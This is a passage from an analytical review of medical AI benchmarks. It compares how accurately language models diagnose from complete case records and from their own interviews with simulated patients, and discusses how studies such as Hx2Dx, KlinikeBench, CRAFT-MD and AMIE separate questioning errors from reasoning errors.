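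Every loss of accuracy was statistically significant by McNemar's test, after a correction for testing several models. GPT-6 Luna lost the most points and fell from first place to third. It was 4.2 points ahead of GLM 5.3 Flash when both read the finished case and 7.0 points behind when both had to gather the evidence themselves. A clinic choosing between these two for patient intake by their accuracy on complete records would therefore have picked the less accurate one. Luna's difficulty seems to be mainly with interviewing, since it diagnosed about as well as GLM when given GLM's transcripts.

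Among the smaller models, Ministral 8B lost fewer points than GPT-6 Luna but kept a smaller share of its static accuracy (39% versus 56%, last column). The point loss is more useful for estimating how many additional patients would get a wrong diagnosis, while the share kept is fairer for comparing models whose static accuracy differed widely. Luna is far from GLM and DeepSeek on both measures.

Most of the seven models are small or are faster, cheaper versions of larger ones, and none is a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Three lack built-in reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that models commonly lose a lot of accuracy when they must gather the information themselves, but weak evidence of how much the strongest systems would lose. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that larger reasoning models and specialised medical models still need testing. The two largest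 and two smallest losses all occurred in the four models with built-in reasoning, so reasoning alone does not prevent the problem.

The static scores are also an unusually high standard. A published case often includes the biopsy, culture or scan that settled the diagnosis, and Ravenda and colleagues note that such results may point to the answer by themselves. In the back-pain case, the static prompt would contain the positive *Brucella* culture, while a model in conversation could suspect a spinal infection and still fail because the only test it requested was an MRI scan, which was unavailable. The gathering loss therefore combines missed questions, missed tests and the loss of hints from what a finished record includes. A third setting, with the patient's full script but no test results, would separate the effect of an incomplete history from that of incomplete tests.

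Memorisation could also exaggerate the drop in accuracy. A model trained on a published case is more likely to recognise it from the full text than from a one-sentence complaint, so memorisation would raise the static score more than the conversational one. Ravenda and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing older cases with newer ones.

Ravenda and colleagues also report conversational accuracy by specialty, averaged over the seven models. Lung disease was the hardest large group, at 26.9% of 55 cases. Accuracy was 51.6% on 35 endocrinology cases and 58.0% on 17 in obstetrics and gynaecology, though such small groups give imprecise estimates. They suggest that lung cases are hard because the decisive evidence often lies in imaging, breathing tests or exposures at work, which are not closely connected to the opening complaint. That is plausible, but these scores measure accuracy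 in conversation, not how much accuracy falls when the model must ask for the evidence. Lung cases might also be harder to diagnose from a complete record.

Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, compared the two settings across different kinds of case. Their benchmark, EviMed, has 200 cases from each of five sources, and ten models interviewed a simulated patient and requested test results for up to 16 turns. GPT-5, the strongest of the ten, had these results:

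| Source of cases | Static (%) | Conversational (%) | Gathering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination-style cases | 97.5 | 78.0 | 19.5 |
| Skin disease | 93.5 | 75.0 | 18.5 |
| Hospital records | 64.0 | 47.0 | 17.0 |
| Complex published cases | 75.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Rare diseases | 75.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

GPT-5 was equally accurate on the complex and rare-disease cases when it had all the evidence, but when it had to ask for the evidence, the drops in its accuracy on the two sets differed by 10 points. It was least accurate on the hospital records when given the full text, yet its accuracy fell least on them. Accuracy with all the evidence is therefore a poor guide to the size of the drop, even within a single model.

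The percentages that Long and colleagues print beside each conversational score are easy to misread because they give the fall as a share of static accuracy, not in percentage points. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on rare diseases fell 38 points, from 75.0% to 37.0%, which is printed as "51%". But their average fall of about 20% across all models and sources matches the average fall in percentage points.

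Long and colleagues also checked whether splitting the cases into single facts for the simulator had lost information. A model's diagnostic accuracy with the original text and with the separated facts differed by no more than 2.5 points on any source. The model could therefore obtain nearly the same evidence in principle, but the turn cap may have prevented it. The average rare-disease case contained about 35 facts, and the patient revealed at most two per answer, so a model with only 16 turns would have struggled to collect them all even without wasting a question.

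The prompts also differed, in that the static one required the model to reason before giving its diagnosis and the basic conversational one did not. On the rare-disease cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the static setting to 15.5% in conversation. When Long and colleagues made it write out its reasoning before each action, it reached 24.0% on the same cases, which reduced its gathering loss from 52.5 points to 44.0. A published loss therefore depends on the model's instructions as well as the model itself.

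### When conversation appears to improve accuracy

*KlinikeBench*, however, reports that some models were more accurate in conversation than with a single prompt. On its 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points, GPT-5.4-mini gained 8.7, and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.4. Two DeepSeek models were less accurate in conversation. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%.

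GPT-5.4 could get more evidence in conversation than it was given in the single prompt, so its gains do not show that it diagnoses better when it has to ask. The single prompt contained only intake facts: the main complaint, its severity and duration, basic personal details, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history. In conversation, the model had 32 turns in which it could also order examinations, blood tests and scans. For the back-pain patient, it could have asked for the spine examination and the blood culture, but the single prompt would have left out both findings.

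A little algebra shows what is missing from the comparison. Let $I$ be a model's accuracy from the intake facts alone, $C$ its accuracy in conversation, and $F$ the accuracy it would have had if the prompt had also contained the test results. The gathering loss is

$$F - C = (F - I) - (C - I).$$

KlinikeBench measured $C - I$, the change in accuracy from the intake prompt to the conversation. The other term, $F - I$, is how much accuracy a model gains when it is given the test results without having to ask. GPT-5.4 scored 80.2% in conversation, which puts its accuracy from the intake facts at 67.3%. If the test results would have raised that to 90%, GPT-5.4 had a gathering loss of 9.8 points despite its apparent gain. If they would have raised it to only 75%, the conversation itself helped, because GPT-5.4 scored 5.2 points higher than it would have when given the results. We can't tell which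 is true without $F$, although Wong and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that test results often improve accuracy considerably.

The DeepSeek results are easier to interpret because both models became much less accurate even though more evidence was available to them. Unless the test results would have misled them, having to gather the evidence lowered their accuracy by at least 34.5 and 46.2 points. It is less clear that poor questioning was the cause, since DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics that clinicians had marked as essential. The models also had to order tests and record the diagnosis through a command interface, so some failures may reflect trouble with the software. KlinikeBench describes the comparison as a test of evidence gathering and dialogue control as well as diagnosis.

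A related DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, had the smallest gathering loss of the seven models in Hx2Dx. The two DeepSeek models are different versions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason for caution about judging how well any model interviews from one benchmark.

The comparisons in KlinikeBench and CRAFT-MD are biased in opposite directions. KlinikeBench makes conversation look better than it should, because the model could obtain evidence in conversation that the single prompt lacked. In CRAFT-MD, some vignettes contained evidence that the interviewing model was not instructed to seek, which makes conversation look worse. When the two settings offer different evidence, the difference in accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model gathers evidence, and it can even have the wrong sign.

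### Having little information and having to ask for more

A model that must interview the patient is at a disadvantage because it has less information than a model given the whole case and must choose what to ask. Researchers can isolate the effect of limited information by revealing each case in fixed stages, without having the model ask questions.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case asks the reader about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models received the material in the same order as a human reader would, and the researchers ran every case three times.

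All the models failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis, but failure rates for the final diagnosis were below 40% (HealthDay, 2026). The models didn't have to ask for any patient information, so poor interviewing can't explain the weak differentials. A model that takes a history may begin with a poor list of possible diagnoses, which would make it harder to choose useful questions.

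The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring, however. The model received credit for a question only if it selected every correct option and no wrong ones. Suppose the answer key for the back-pain patient listed a strain, a slipped disc, a fracture, an infection and a cancer. A model that named only four of these would fail, as would one that named all five and added a kidney stone. A clinician would find either list far more useful than one that was entirely wrong.

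Other results from the same study suggest a smaller gap. In a statistical model of accuracy on individual questions, accuracy was about 21 points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on differential-diagnosis questions, roughly half the gap in failure rates. Mass General Brigham states that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. That is also hard to reconcile with a failure rate of up to 40%, unless the two figures use different scoring.

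*Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* supports this reading. It also used 29 cases from the Merck Manual, the North American name for the same work, but clinical experts scored the answers on a graded scale. DeepSeek scored 73.0% for differential diagnosis and 97.7% for final diagnosis. Early diagnosis was still its weakest area, but a score of 73.0% indicates that the model was usually broadly right rather than failing four times out of five.

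Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings switched off, so their figures may understate what some of the models could do. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a combined score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the others. Both groups did worst on differential diagnosis.

A more basic limitation is that the task changes along with the amount of information. Listing every reasonable possibility might be harder than naming one disease, even with the complete case. The stepwise experiment by Buckley and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the models the same task at every stage, and they still became more accurate as the case unfolded. Limited information clearly reduces accuracy even when the model doesn't have to choose what to ask.

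CRAFT-MD comes closest to separating the two disadvantages on the same cases. In addition to the vignette and the full interview, Johri and colleagues asked each model for a diagnosis from the patient's first description alone. They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the patient's answers from each finished interview as a single paragraph, adding no new facts, and asked for a diagnosis from that. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

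| Information given to GPT-4 | With options (%) | Free text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's first description | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| The full interview | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| The interview rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9 | 27.2 |
| The complete vignette | 82.0 | 48.6 |

With answer options, GPT-4 was 30.0 points more accurate when given the complete vignette than when given only the first description. Asking its own questions raised its accuracy by 10.7 points. In free text, the complete vignette added 35.3 points and GPT-4's own questions added 13.1. In both formats, its questions produced a little over a third of the gain from the complete vignette. For GPT-3.5, the share was less than a fifth. With options, Mistral-v2-7b was 2.2 points less accurate after its interview than before it.

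Rewriting the interview as a paragraph raised GPT-4's accuracy by 4.2 points when it chose from answer options, much as it had helped GPT-3.5 in MediQ. The rewriting made no significant difference when GPT-4 answered in free text. Most of the remaining gap was due to information that the interview had not brought out, including any examination findings and test results that GPT-4 was not instructed to request.

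## Whether the errors come from questioning or from reasoning

A model can misdiagnose the constructed patient with back pain because it never asks about night sweats, travel or food. It can also learn of the sweats and identify infection as a possibility, but give its diagnosis before ordering a blood culture. Or it can obtain the culture result, attribute the bacteria to contamination and diagnose muscle strain. The grader gives all three interviews the same mark, but a developer would have to fix what the model asks in the first, when it stops in the second, and how it interprets the findings in the third.

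Mohamed and colleagues found signs of both incomplete questioning and early stopping. Depending on the model, 90–99% of the questions were relevant, but the interviews filled only 10–37% of the fields in the case record. The models ended 45–100% of their interviews before the turn limit. These figures don't establish how many errors each problem caused, since a model may stop early because it already has enough evidence. Some errors may also come from the marking. The model had to finish with a one-line diagnosis that the grader marked right or wrong, so the grader would probably reject "spinal infection or cancer", even though a doctor could act on it.

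*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes models that stopped too early on cancer cases. They used about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 25.7% in the third. Several requested only one or two items before making a diagnosis, and did not check genetic tests or the response to treatment. Skipping a result is an error only if it could have changed the diagnosis, but such results often determine the exact type of cancer.

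### A formula for the two sources of error

Let $s$ be the share of interviews in which the model obtained enough evidence to support the right diagnosis. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy in those interviews and $a_0$ its accuracy in the others. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0.$$

Unasked questions and early stopping both lower $s$, while misreading the evidence lowers $a_1$. The value of $a_0$ is usually above zero because a model can guess a common disease correctly. Two invented models show why the total alone says little about the cause:

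| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with enough evidence ($s$) | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy with enough evidence ($a_1$) | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy without it ($a_0$) | 20% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy if every interview obtained enough evidence | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model always interpreted sufficient evidence correctly | 60% | 80% |

Model A would improve most from better interviewing and model B from better reasoning. Raising $s$, the share of interviews that are sufficient, by 10 percentage points would add 6 points to A's accuracy and 4 to B's, because each newly sufficient interview raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by $a_1 - a_0$.

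These forecasts assume that the newly sufficient interviews would be as easy to diagnose as the existing ones, which is optimistic because cases where a model misses the evidence are probably harder in other ways too. Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough before using the formula. In the back-pain case, the culture result alone would settle the diagnosis, but a clinician might accept the sweats, the trip and the cheese as enough to rank brucellosis first.

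### Giving every model the same interview

Researchers can avoid defining "enough" by having one model diagnose from another's interview. Ravenda and colleagues did this with the 1,000 interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate of their seven models in conversation. They removed GLM's final diagnoses and asked the other six models to finish the encounters. Each model received GLM's questions and test requests as if they were its own, along with the patient's answers, the test results and the images, but not GLM's hidden reasoning.

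In the table, the last two columns divide each model's gathering loss in two:

| Model | Accuracy from GLM's interviews (%) | Drop from complete record to GLM's interviews (points) | Drop from GLM's interviews to the model's own (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.3 | 27.6 | 8.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54.4 | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.1 | 21.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 52.2 | 22.5 | 13.7 |
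| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0 | 9.9 | 24.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.9 | 10.2 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 83.9% with the complete record and 47.4% when it interviewed the patient itself. With interviews by GLM, the best available interviewer, its accuracy was 56.3%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 57.9% with the complete record to 23.6% with its own interviews, but was 48.0% with GLM's, which recovered about 71% of the loss.

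When a model diagnoses less accurately from its own interviews than from GLM's, the drop measures how much worse it interviews than GLM, because the same model makes the diagnosis both times. Llama trailed GLM by 30.8 points when each conducted its own interviews but by only 6.4 when both used GLM's, so worse interviewing explains most of its disadvantage. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that weaker models do badly in conversation mainly because they fail to obtain the evidence, and this conclusion is well supported for this comparison.

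Luna lost much more accuracy than Llama when the models had only the evidence from GLM's interviews instead of the complete record, probably because Luna could make better use of the missing evidence. Its lead over Llama fell from 26.0 points with the complete record to 8.3 points with GLM's interviews. Strong reasoning improves accuracy less when there is less evidence to reason about, so a score cannot be divided into separate, fixed contributions from questioning and reasoning.

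Two features of the exchange would exaggerate the benefit of better questions, especially for the smaller models. The transcripts include GLM's written readings of scans and other images, so a model that reads images poorly received help with interpretation as well as with questioning. GLM's choices also reveal what it suspected. A model that sees a request for a *Brucella* culture in "its own" earlier turns has a strong hint even before it reads the result.

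The drop in accuracy from the complete record to GLM's interviews is hard to interpret for a different reason, because the form of the evidence changes along with its amount. A model must find the relevant facts in a long dialogue instead of an organised case, and earlier experiments showed that rewriting a dialogue as a paragraph can raise accuracy without adding any facts. Turning the complete record into a dialogue of similar length would show how much of Luna's 27.6-point drop comes from the format.

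The scoring counts partially correct diagnoses as successes, and these made up 67–76% of the three smaller models' successes in their own interviews. Some of the improvement with GLM's interviews may therefore come from naming the right category of disease but not the disease itself.

### Longer interviews

Ravenda and colleagues found that, for most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and included about one more test. This suggests that the models did not fail mainly because they stopped too early. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by 21.7 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both finished after about 20–25 turns, and their accuracy differed by 14.9 points.

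Difficult cases lead to both longer interviews and a higher risk of error, which could hide a benefit of asking more questions. Experiments that vary the turn cap on the same cases are therefore better evidence. Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy usually stopped improving after 6–12 turns, although the models' questions became more relevant. Long and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on complex published cases and found that accuracy and evidence coverage both rose steeply over the first few turns, then levelled off. GLM, the best interviewer in Hx2Dx, requested markedly more tests than the other models, so the amount of investigation matters somewhat, but raising the turn cap does little once a model has run out of useful questions.

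*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why extra questions help so little. Its simulated patients have between one and four conditions, and the model must name all of them. In controlled experiments, GPT-5.6 fixed on the disease suggested by the opening complaint and kept asking about it. It found a second disease mainly when a fact it had already seen suggested that disease. When the researchers made it ask more questions, the diagnoses it added were mostly wrong. It also asked more questions than a simple decision tree that always chose the most informative question, yet it learned less.

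GPT-5.6 also had trouble using evidence it already had. On one of the benchmark's two case collections, it named exactly the right set of conditions for 11% of patients when given the complete record and 8% after an interview. A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, recovered 79–99% of the sets from the same records, so the records contained the necessary information. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, since a program fitted to artificial cases can learn the rules that generated them. Exact scoring is also strict, because one extra diagnosis counts as a failure. Still, these results are hard to explain by poor questioning alone.

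### AMIE and physicians interviewing actors

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, found no disadvantage in AMIE's questioning of patients. AMIE is a Google system trained specifically for diagnostic conversations, partly through simulated consultations with automated feedback. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. They performed each scenario twice by text chat, in random order, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians. AMIE and the physician then each gave a differential diagnosis.

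Three specialists judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis. AMIE had significantly higher top-*k* accuracy than the physicians for every *k* from 1 to 10. Its advantage at higher *k* is partly because the physicians listed an average of only 5.36 diagnoses out of a possible ten, but list length cannot explain its higher top-1 accuracy.

To find the source of AMIE's advantage, Tu and colleagues had it diagnose the same scenarios from the physicians' interviews. It was about as accurate as with its own interviews, with no significant difference at any *k*. Its accuracy was also similar between the two sets of interviews when they cut both short at the same turn, and the first ten turns of either usually contained enough information for its diagnosis. They conclude that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at obtaining information and better at turning it into a differential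 diagnosis.

AMIE and the physicians seem to have had similar values of $s$ in the formula, and AMIE had a higher $a_1$. Both values of $s$ could still have been low, because the exchange compares AMIE's questions with the physicians' rather than with a complete record, and both could have missed the same facts. Hx2Dx measures the shortfall from a complete record, which is one reason the two studies can both be right.

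The tasks also differed. AMIE could not order tests during the conversation, while many Hx2Dx cases depend on a biopsy, culture or scan that the model must request unprompted. AMIE's training in consultations may have given it an interviewing skill that general models lack. The physicians used an unfamiliar text interface and may have interviewed less well than they would in person or by telephone, so matching them in this setting is weaker evidence of skilled questioning than matching them in a consulting room. Researchers have since tried AMIE with patients in a clinic.

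The evidence that AMIE reasoned better is also weaker than the evidence for the headline result. An automatic grader, rather than the specialists, scored the exchange. On its scores, AMIE's advantage over the physicians was significant only from top-4 accuracy upwards, where its longer lists of diagnoses help. A reverse exchange, with physicians diagnosing from AMIE's interviews, would help check whether its transcripts are equally informative to a human reader.

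### Selecting the interviews with enough evidence

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, tried to measure $a_1$ more directly by using only interviews that had gathered enough evidence. They built simulated patients from the records of 437 people in intensive care in Boston, and had 12 models interview them for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 read each dialogue and judged whether it contained enough evidence to support at least one of the reference diagnoses. Between 298 and 332 interviews per model passed. To compare the models fairly, they used the 190 encounters for which all 12 models' interviews had passed.

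The models' average diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on these encounters than on all cases. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 3.81 out of 5 on these encounters and 3.55 on all cases. The small gains seem to suggest that most errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing evidence.

However, the scale makes the gains look smaller than they are. Every answer starts with 5 points, and GPT-5 deducts 0.5 for a partial match, 1 for a plausible but incomplete diagnosis and 1.5 for a completely wrong one. It also deducts points for faults such as omitted facts and unsupported assumptions. A completely wrong diagnosis with otherwise faultless reasoning would therefore score 3.5, higher than the overall average of every model except GPT-5.5. Only 1.5 points separate an exact match from a completely wrong diagnosis, so a gain of 0.28 is nearly a fifth of that range.

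The comparison group also includes the selected encounters, which further reduces the measured difference. The 190 selected encounters are 43% of the 442 hospital admissions in the main dataset. If the averages cover all 442, the selected encounters scored about 0.26 to 0.49 points higher than the other 252.

Selection has the opposite effect, because an encounter entered the group only if all 12 models found enough evidence, including those that asked poor questions. These patients probably had conditions that were easy to recognise from conversation, so the models would have scored higher on them anyway. GPT-5 also had the reference diagnosis when it judged the evidence, and may have been more likely to rate a dialogue as sufficient when the model's diagnosis was correct. The gains therefore do not measure how much the models would improve if they were given the missing facts.

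The scores are still informative about reasoning, because they stayed between 2.82 and 3.81 even when the evidence was supposedly sufficient. But they also partly measure questioning, since a model loses half a point for pursuing only one line of questioning when several diagnoses are reasonable. The scores don't follow accuracy closely either. Claude 4.6 Sonnet named an acceptable diagnosis most often (62.4%) but had an average score of 3.04, while GPT-5.5 averaged 3.55 with an accuracy of 61.1%.

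### Coverage, accuracy and REFINE

Long and colleagues measured how much evidence each model collected and how often its diagnosis was correct. Averaged over their five sources of cases, GPT-5 obtained 43.9% of the relevant facts and diagnosed 56.8% of patients correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, obtained 50.1% of the facts but diagnosed only 22.3% of patients correctly. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 obtained almost the same share of the facts, 49.4%, but reached 32.2% accuracy, so the larger model was more accurate because it used the evidence better, not because it collected more.

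Specialised medical training can make a model worse at interviewing. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on clinical material, was slightly more accurate than Llama when given the full record (37.9% against 35.9%). But in conversation it was about half as accurate (12.9% against 26.5%) and obtained 29.7% of the facts, compared with Llama's 53.0%.

Among rare and complex cases, successful interviews had higher coverage than unsuccessful ones. But as with the other measures, easier cases could produce both higher coverage and more correct diagnoses. Mohamed and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage were not always more accurate. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate interviewer they tested, filled only 14% of the fields in the case record, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled 30% and was right much less often.

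Long and colleagues designed REFINE to help models identify missing information. One component interviews the patient, and a second then summarises the findings. A third proposes a diagnosis, and a fourth checks whether the evidence supports it. If the support is weak, the fourth component lists what is missing and the interview resumes. For example, if the proposed diagnosis for the back-pain patient were muscle strain, it might list fever and sweating as symptoms the interview had not covered.

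With REFINE, GPT-5-mini's average coverage rose from 39.8% to 56.4% and its accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%. Its accuracy on rare diseases roughly doubled to 32.0%, still less than half its accuracy with the full record. Across the five sources, REFINE recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost in conversation.

Most of that improvement came without the checker. A simpler method, in which GPT-5-mini finished its interview and then diagnosed from a summary, reached 51.0% accuracy with 51.9% coverage. The full REFINE method collected more facts but added only half a percentage point of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, REFINE raised accuracy from 22.3% to 26.6% while coverage fell from 50.1% to 46.0%, so the gain can't have come from collecting more evidence overall. Much of the benefit seems to come from separating the interview from the diagnosis and organising the evidence in between.

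The researchers also divided REFINE's roles between two models, which produced this comparison:

| Conducts the interview | Organises, diagnoses and checks | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9 | 58.2 |

When Qwen made the diagnosis, using GPT-5-mini instead of Qwen as the interviewer added only 0.5 points of accuracy. Keeping Qwen as the interviewer and giving the other roles to GPT-5-mini added 31.6 points. Those roles include the checker, which directs the interviewer's next question, so GPT-5-mini was improving Qwen's questions as well as interpreting the answers. Coverage rose by 17.9 points even though Qwen was still asking the questions. This result may therefore conflict less than it appears to with Llama's in Hx2Dx,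 where a better interview added 24.4 points. The best result came from a small model that asked many questions under the direction of a stronger one.

### Training models to ask and to stop

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, trained two small neural networks to assist a language model and called the combined system PPME. They used records from a general hospital in Hangzhou and an intensive care unit in Boston. One network learned to predict diseases from an incomplete history, and the other learned, by trial and error on simulated patients, which questions to ask. Training rewarded the second network for discovering new findings and for asking questions whose answers changed the predicted diseases, and penalized it slightly for each turn.

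The test of PPME used 2,500 held-out cases from each hospital, with ten questions per patient. On the Hangzhou cases, Qwen2.5-72B alone had a top-1 accuracy of 34% and a top-5 accuracy of 56%. Adding the two networks raised these to 49% and 81%. On the Boston cases, it raised top-1 accuracy from 23% to 31%. Allowing 20 questions instead of ten increased PPME's top-1 accuracy by only about one percentage point at either hospital.

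Sun and colleagues also tested where the gain came from, by having Qwen diagnose the Hangzhou cases from PPME's interviews. Qwen's top-1 accuracy rose from 34% to 37% and its top-5 accuracy from 56% to 63%. Better questions therefore explain 3 of the 15 percentage points gained at top-1 and 7 of the 25 at top-5, or about a quarter overall by the researchers' estimate. The rest came from the network that predicts diseases. That network was trained on records from the same hospitals, so its advantage may partly reflect which diseases are common there and might shrink elsewhere.

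For a final diagnosis, DeepSeek R1 asked ten more questions about the ten diseases that PPME considered most likely. Its accuracy was 42% on the Hangzhou cases and 36% on the Boston ones, compared with 39% and 38% when it read the complete records. This nearly closes the gap between conversation and record, but it doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by gathering information through questions, because only the conversational system had the trained networks. DeepSeek R1 might also have done better with the records if it had received PPME's list of likely diseases, and an accuracy of about 40% is a modest standard to match.

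In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to stop asking questions. They found simulated interviews in which the last answer raised a separate model's chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then made a second version of each interview, replacing only the last question with a less useful one, so that the chance stayed below 30%. The model learned to stop after the useful answer and continue after the other. In the back-pain case, a pair might differ only in whether the last question concerned the blood culture or the patient's job. Such pairs discourage a model from stopping merely because the conversation is long. The training data also included written explanations of each decision.

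The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and had it decide when to end interviews that another model was conducting. A third model then made the diagnosis. Letting the trained model decide led to more correct diagnoses than ending every interview after a fixed number of questions equal to the trained model's average. The advantage was smaller on skin cases unlike those in the training data, but the original model and a conventionally trained version both did worse than the fixed rule there.

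In a direct test on 102 interviews, half with enough evidence and half without, the original model chose correctly 56.7% of the time, barely better than chance. CaRT raised this to 66.3%, and a version trained without the written explanations reached 84.9%, though Liu and colleagues suspect that version had adapted too closely to this type of example. They had also excluded interviews that never gave the diagnosing model a reasonable chance of success, so the results apply only to recognising sufficient evidence once it has been found. A model that doesn't ask the questions or order the tests needed for a diagnosis would gain little from knowing when to stop.

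## Correct answers reached without the necessary questions and tests

An interactive test can still reward a poor assessment if it scores only the final diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients send a chatbot the same message about low back pain, and 95 have a muscle strain while five have a spinal infection. One model asks two questions and always diagnoses strain, so it is right 95% of the time but misses every infection. Another asks everyone about fever, night sweats and travel, and orders blood tests when the answers are worrying. It finds all five infections but wrongly suspects infection in six patients with a strain, so it is right 94% of the time. Accuracy ranks the first model higher, although the second is clearly safer.

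An omission can also matter when the diagnosis is right. In the constructed interviews, the model that diagnosed spinal brucellosis never asked about leg weakness or difficulty passing urine. Either symptom would have suggested pressure on the nerves, which needs urgent treatment whatever its cause. Without those questions, the interview did not establish that the patient could safely wait.

Doctors call one common form of this error *premature closure*, the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found it was the most common cognitive factor in diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for something similar by removing the correct option from examination questions. The models still chose a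 wrong answer 55–81% of the time on one set of questions and 53–82% on another. These rates probably overstate how often a model would commit too early in an interview, because the multiple-choice format encourages picking an option. But the models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions, and to 78% of 191 adversarial queries written by physicians.

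### Scoring the whole encounter

*KlinikeBench* scores the assessment as well as the diagnosis. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote its 333 tasks. For each task, they started from a disease, chose which findings the patient would have and which would be absent, and described the patient's background and way of talking. They used a language model to help with the wording, then tested the simulated encounter and revised the task before approving it.

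Each task also has a hidden scoring key that lists the acceptable diagnoses, the topics the model must ask about, the tests and other actions it must carry out, and limits on the details of those actions. The median task has four required topics and five required actions.

For task $i$, let $D_i$ be 1 if the diagnosis is acceptable and 0 if it is not. In the same way, $W_i$ records whether the model carried out every required action, and $A_i$ whether it kept within the limits. $H_i$ is the share of required topics that the model asked about. The task counts as a strict success when

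$$s_i = D_i\,W_i\,A_i\,\mathbf{1}[H_i = 1]$$

equals 1. The last factor is 1 only if the model asked about every required topic. Because the formula multiplies the four conditions, failing any one of them makes the whole score zero. The strict success rate is the average over all $N$ tasks:

$$\text{strict success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

The benchmark tested 31 models once on each task. The table gives results for seven of them, in percentages. The last column is the average share of required topics that a model covered, not the share of tasks in which it covered all of them.

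| Model | Strict success | Correct diagnosis | All required actions | Required topics asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8 | 90.7 | 49.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 22.2 | 83.2 | 35.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9 | 80.8 | 53.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.9 | 73.9 | 35.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 3.6 | 84.4 | 8.7 | 78.3 |

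Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict success rate, meeting all four conditions in 29.4% of cases, but it diagnosed 90.7% correctly. Every strict success includes a correct diagnosis, so in 61.3% of cases, about two-thirds of its correct diagnoses, the model named the disease but failed at least one other condition. GPT-5.3-codex failed at least one other condition in 96% of its correct diagnoses.

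Accuracy also poorly predicted which model did the more complete assessment. GPT-5.4-mini was 10.5 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.3-codex, yet it met all the conditions more than four times as often. With 333 tasks, a strict success rate near 29% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is less certain than the contrast between these two.

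When a task counts as complete only if the model carries out every required action, a few omissions can greatly lower the completion rate. Suppose every task had five required actions and a model had an independent 85% chance of carrying out each one. It would complete all five in $0.85^5$, or about 44%, of tasks, almost exactly Claude Opus 5's rate. GPT-5.3-codex's rate of 8.7% corresponds to about a 61% chance per action. Real omissions are not independent, and the number of required actions varies from 1 to 19. Still, the calculation suggests that Claude Opus 5 usually left out one action or none, while GPT-5.3-codex left out about two in a typical case.

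### Whether required lists penalise good practice

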